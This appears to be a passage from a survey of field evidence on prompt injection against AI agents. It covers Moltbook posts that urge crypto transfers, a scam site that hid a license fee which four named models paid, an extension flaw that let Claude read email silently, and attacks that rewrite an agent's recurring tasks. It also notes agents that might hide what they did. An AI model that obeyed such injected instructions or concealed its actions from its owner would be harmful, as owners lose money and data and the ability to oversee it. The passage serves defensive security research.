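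This was an adaptive attack, and it evidently reached many real agents. But the researchers couldn't calculate a success rate because they didn't know which models the visitors used or how many agents had read a post without opening the link. Browsing agents also routinely open links, so a visit doesn't necessarily mean that a model obeyed an instruction. In *Prompt Injection Experiment* (2026), a website owner hid a harmless two-part instruction on the site's pages for 11 days. No visitor completed both parts, and at least one web crawler seems to have mechanically extracted the hidden address and fetched it.

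Some Moltbook agents publicly resisted attacks. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* describes posts designed to make agents transfer cryptocurrency. Other agents replied to these posts, explaining the attack and warning readers. The researchers could not confirm whether any transfer succeeded. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, found that posts with instructions drew more warnings than other posts. However, they counted any post containing a word such as "should" or "use" as having instructions, and they had no data on whether agents carried the instructions out.

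### Which part failed

Reports of real attacks rarely name the underlying model. The cases below do, but all are tests or demonstrations by security researchers, and none is a confirmed theft.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, from the security company Zscaler, describes a real scam site that posed as documentation for a programming library. Hidden text presented a $3 license fee as a routine step in getting the software to work. Zscaler tested 26 models by sending an agent with a simulated payment tool to the site. Four paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models accepted the fee as part of the user's task. The agent's permissions were also at fault because they let it spend without limit. A spending limit would have capped the losses from repeated payments, but only requiring approval for each purchase would have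 given the user a chance to stop the first one.

A second real site impersonated a cryptocurrency service, and whether agents were fooled by it depended on what else they had read. GPT-5.4 judged the fake site legitimate when it saw other sources but not the official site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so when it saw only the fake. No model made this mistake when the official site was included. The surrounding software contributed to both errors by not giving the models the evidence they needed.

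*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. The extension started certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, without checking that the click was real. Another extension could fake a click and make Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar. Better judgment about web pages or peer agents would not have helped, because the fault was in the extension's software and Claude received what looked like a genuine request from its user. Manifold rated the flaw high, but critical for users who had let Claude act without asking, because Claude would then read their data silently.

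**OpenClaw with different models.** The Decoder reported a security test in which OpenClaw scored 2 out of 100 with Gemini 3 Pro, 4 with Codex 5.1 Max and 39 with Claude Opus 4.5, so the choice of model clearly mattered. But 91% of injections succeeded with Gemini 3 Pro, which resisted nearly all attacks on AgentDojo. The two tests used different attacks, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to OpenClaw's software, but Gemini 3 Pro was evidently not safe inside OpenClaw despite its good benchmark score.

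The program around the model can vary just as much. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) compared six versions of the program. Attempts to gain a foothold succeeded 18% of the time against OpenClaw, 64% against AutoClaw and never against MaxClaw. Judging by the percentages, each version probably faced only 11 attempts, and the versions may have used different models.

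Some failures don't involve a model. Moltbook exposed a database that, according to Zenity Labs, let anyone take control of agents on the site. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) examined 162 Reddit posts and 180 software reports about OpenClaw's security and identified 59 kinds of weakness. Prompt injection is one of many concerns for the people who run these agents.

### Exposure and access

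How often an agent follows an injection depends on what it reads as well as on its model:

$$\text{injections followed}=\text{items read}\times\text{share with an injection}\times\text{chance of following it}.$$

The table below combines the rates from the web replay with the share of injections on the web and on Moltbook. It assumes that models would follow Moltbook's injections as often as those on web pages, which nobody has tested.

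| Reading | Small model (4.2%) | Medium or closed model (0.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pages from Common Crawl | 1 in 3 million pages | 1 in 21 million pages |
| Moltbook posts from the first three days | 1 in 940 posts | 1 in 6,500 posts |

Choosing the better model reduces the risk by a factor of seven, while moving from the web to Moltbook increases it by a factor of about 3,000. An agent that fetched 15 new posts every 30 minutes would read 720 a day. At these rates, the better model would follow an injection about once every nine days, and the small model about three times every four days. If owners had the better model read seven times as much, it would follow injections about as often as the small one.

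The harm a successful injection can do depends on the agent's access. A researcher at the security company Forcepoint, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, considers a browser assistant low-risk if it can only summarize. Every model in the web replay could only summarize, so the worst result was a bad summary. Irregular's *Lessons from Moltbook and OpenClaw* describes the other extreme, in which an attacker gets an agent to rewrite its own list of recurring tasks. The agent then treats the attacker's instruction as its owner's, and one success can lead to repeated spending, stolen passwords or deleted files.

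### What field evidence leaves out

Successful attacks may be the least likely to become public. If an agent hides what it did, its owner has nothing to report, and a company that discovers a takeover may keep it private. In the payment scam, nobody can tell from the cryptocurrency wallet whether an agent ever paid. The wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, so Zscaler thought the payments might come from earlier attacks.

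Success rates may also be low because attackers have made little effort. Most injections on the web are fixed text that the attackers never tested on a current model. Google expects this to change, because more capable agents are worth more to an attacker and automation makes attacks cheaper. More capable agents could therefore attract better attacks even as they become more resistant to the old ones.

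Incident counts can't be used to rank models either. A popular model will appear in more incidents, and so will a model that owners trust with email, money and unattended work. Owners are likely to give the strongest models that trust. A fair comparison would need data on how many agents run on each model, what they read and what they could do, and none of the field studies has that data.

### Agreement and disagreement with laboratory results

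In the web replay, as in fixed benchmarks, familiar attacks rarely worked on capable models. Zscaler's results also fit the laboratory evidence that capability does not guarantee resistance, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, which paid the fake fee, was the most vulnerable model in the contest run by Dziemian and colleagues. Strong models ignored the obvious version of Zenity's trial posts but responded to a revised one, the same pattern seen with adaptive attacks in the laboratory.

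The replay seems to contradict the tests by Xu and colleagues, in which the smallest Qwen3 and Gemma 4 agents were the hardest to hijack. The attacker's tasks probably explain the difference. Most injections on the web only instruct the model to write different text, such as random numbers or a fixed phrase, and even a model too weak to use tools well can do that.

The results differ most in how often attacks succeed. Medium and closed models followed fewer than 1% of the injections from real pages, while the automated attackers that Kurakin and colleagues built succeeded against several capable models in more than 90% of scenarios. Those attackers adapted to their targets, whereas nobody had revised the web injections for the models that read them. The low rate on real pages would therefore be a poor guide to how often attacks aimed at a specific agent succeed.

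Field evidence on malicious peers is too limited to confirm or refute laboratory results such as those of *AgentWorm*. Zenity saw agents republish variations of its posts, which suggests that such content can spread outside the laboratory, but it counted visits to a link and did not trace which agents had influenced others.
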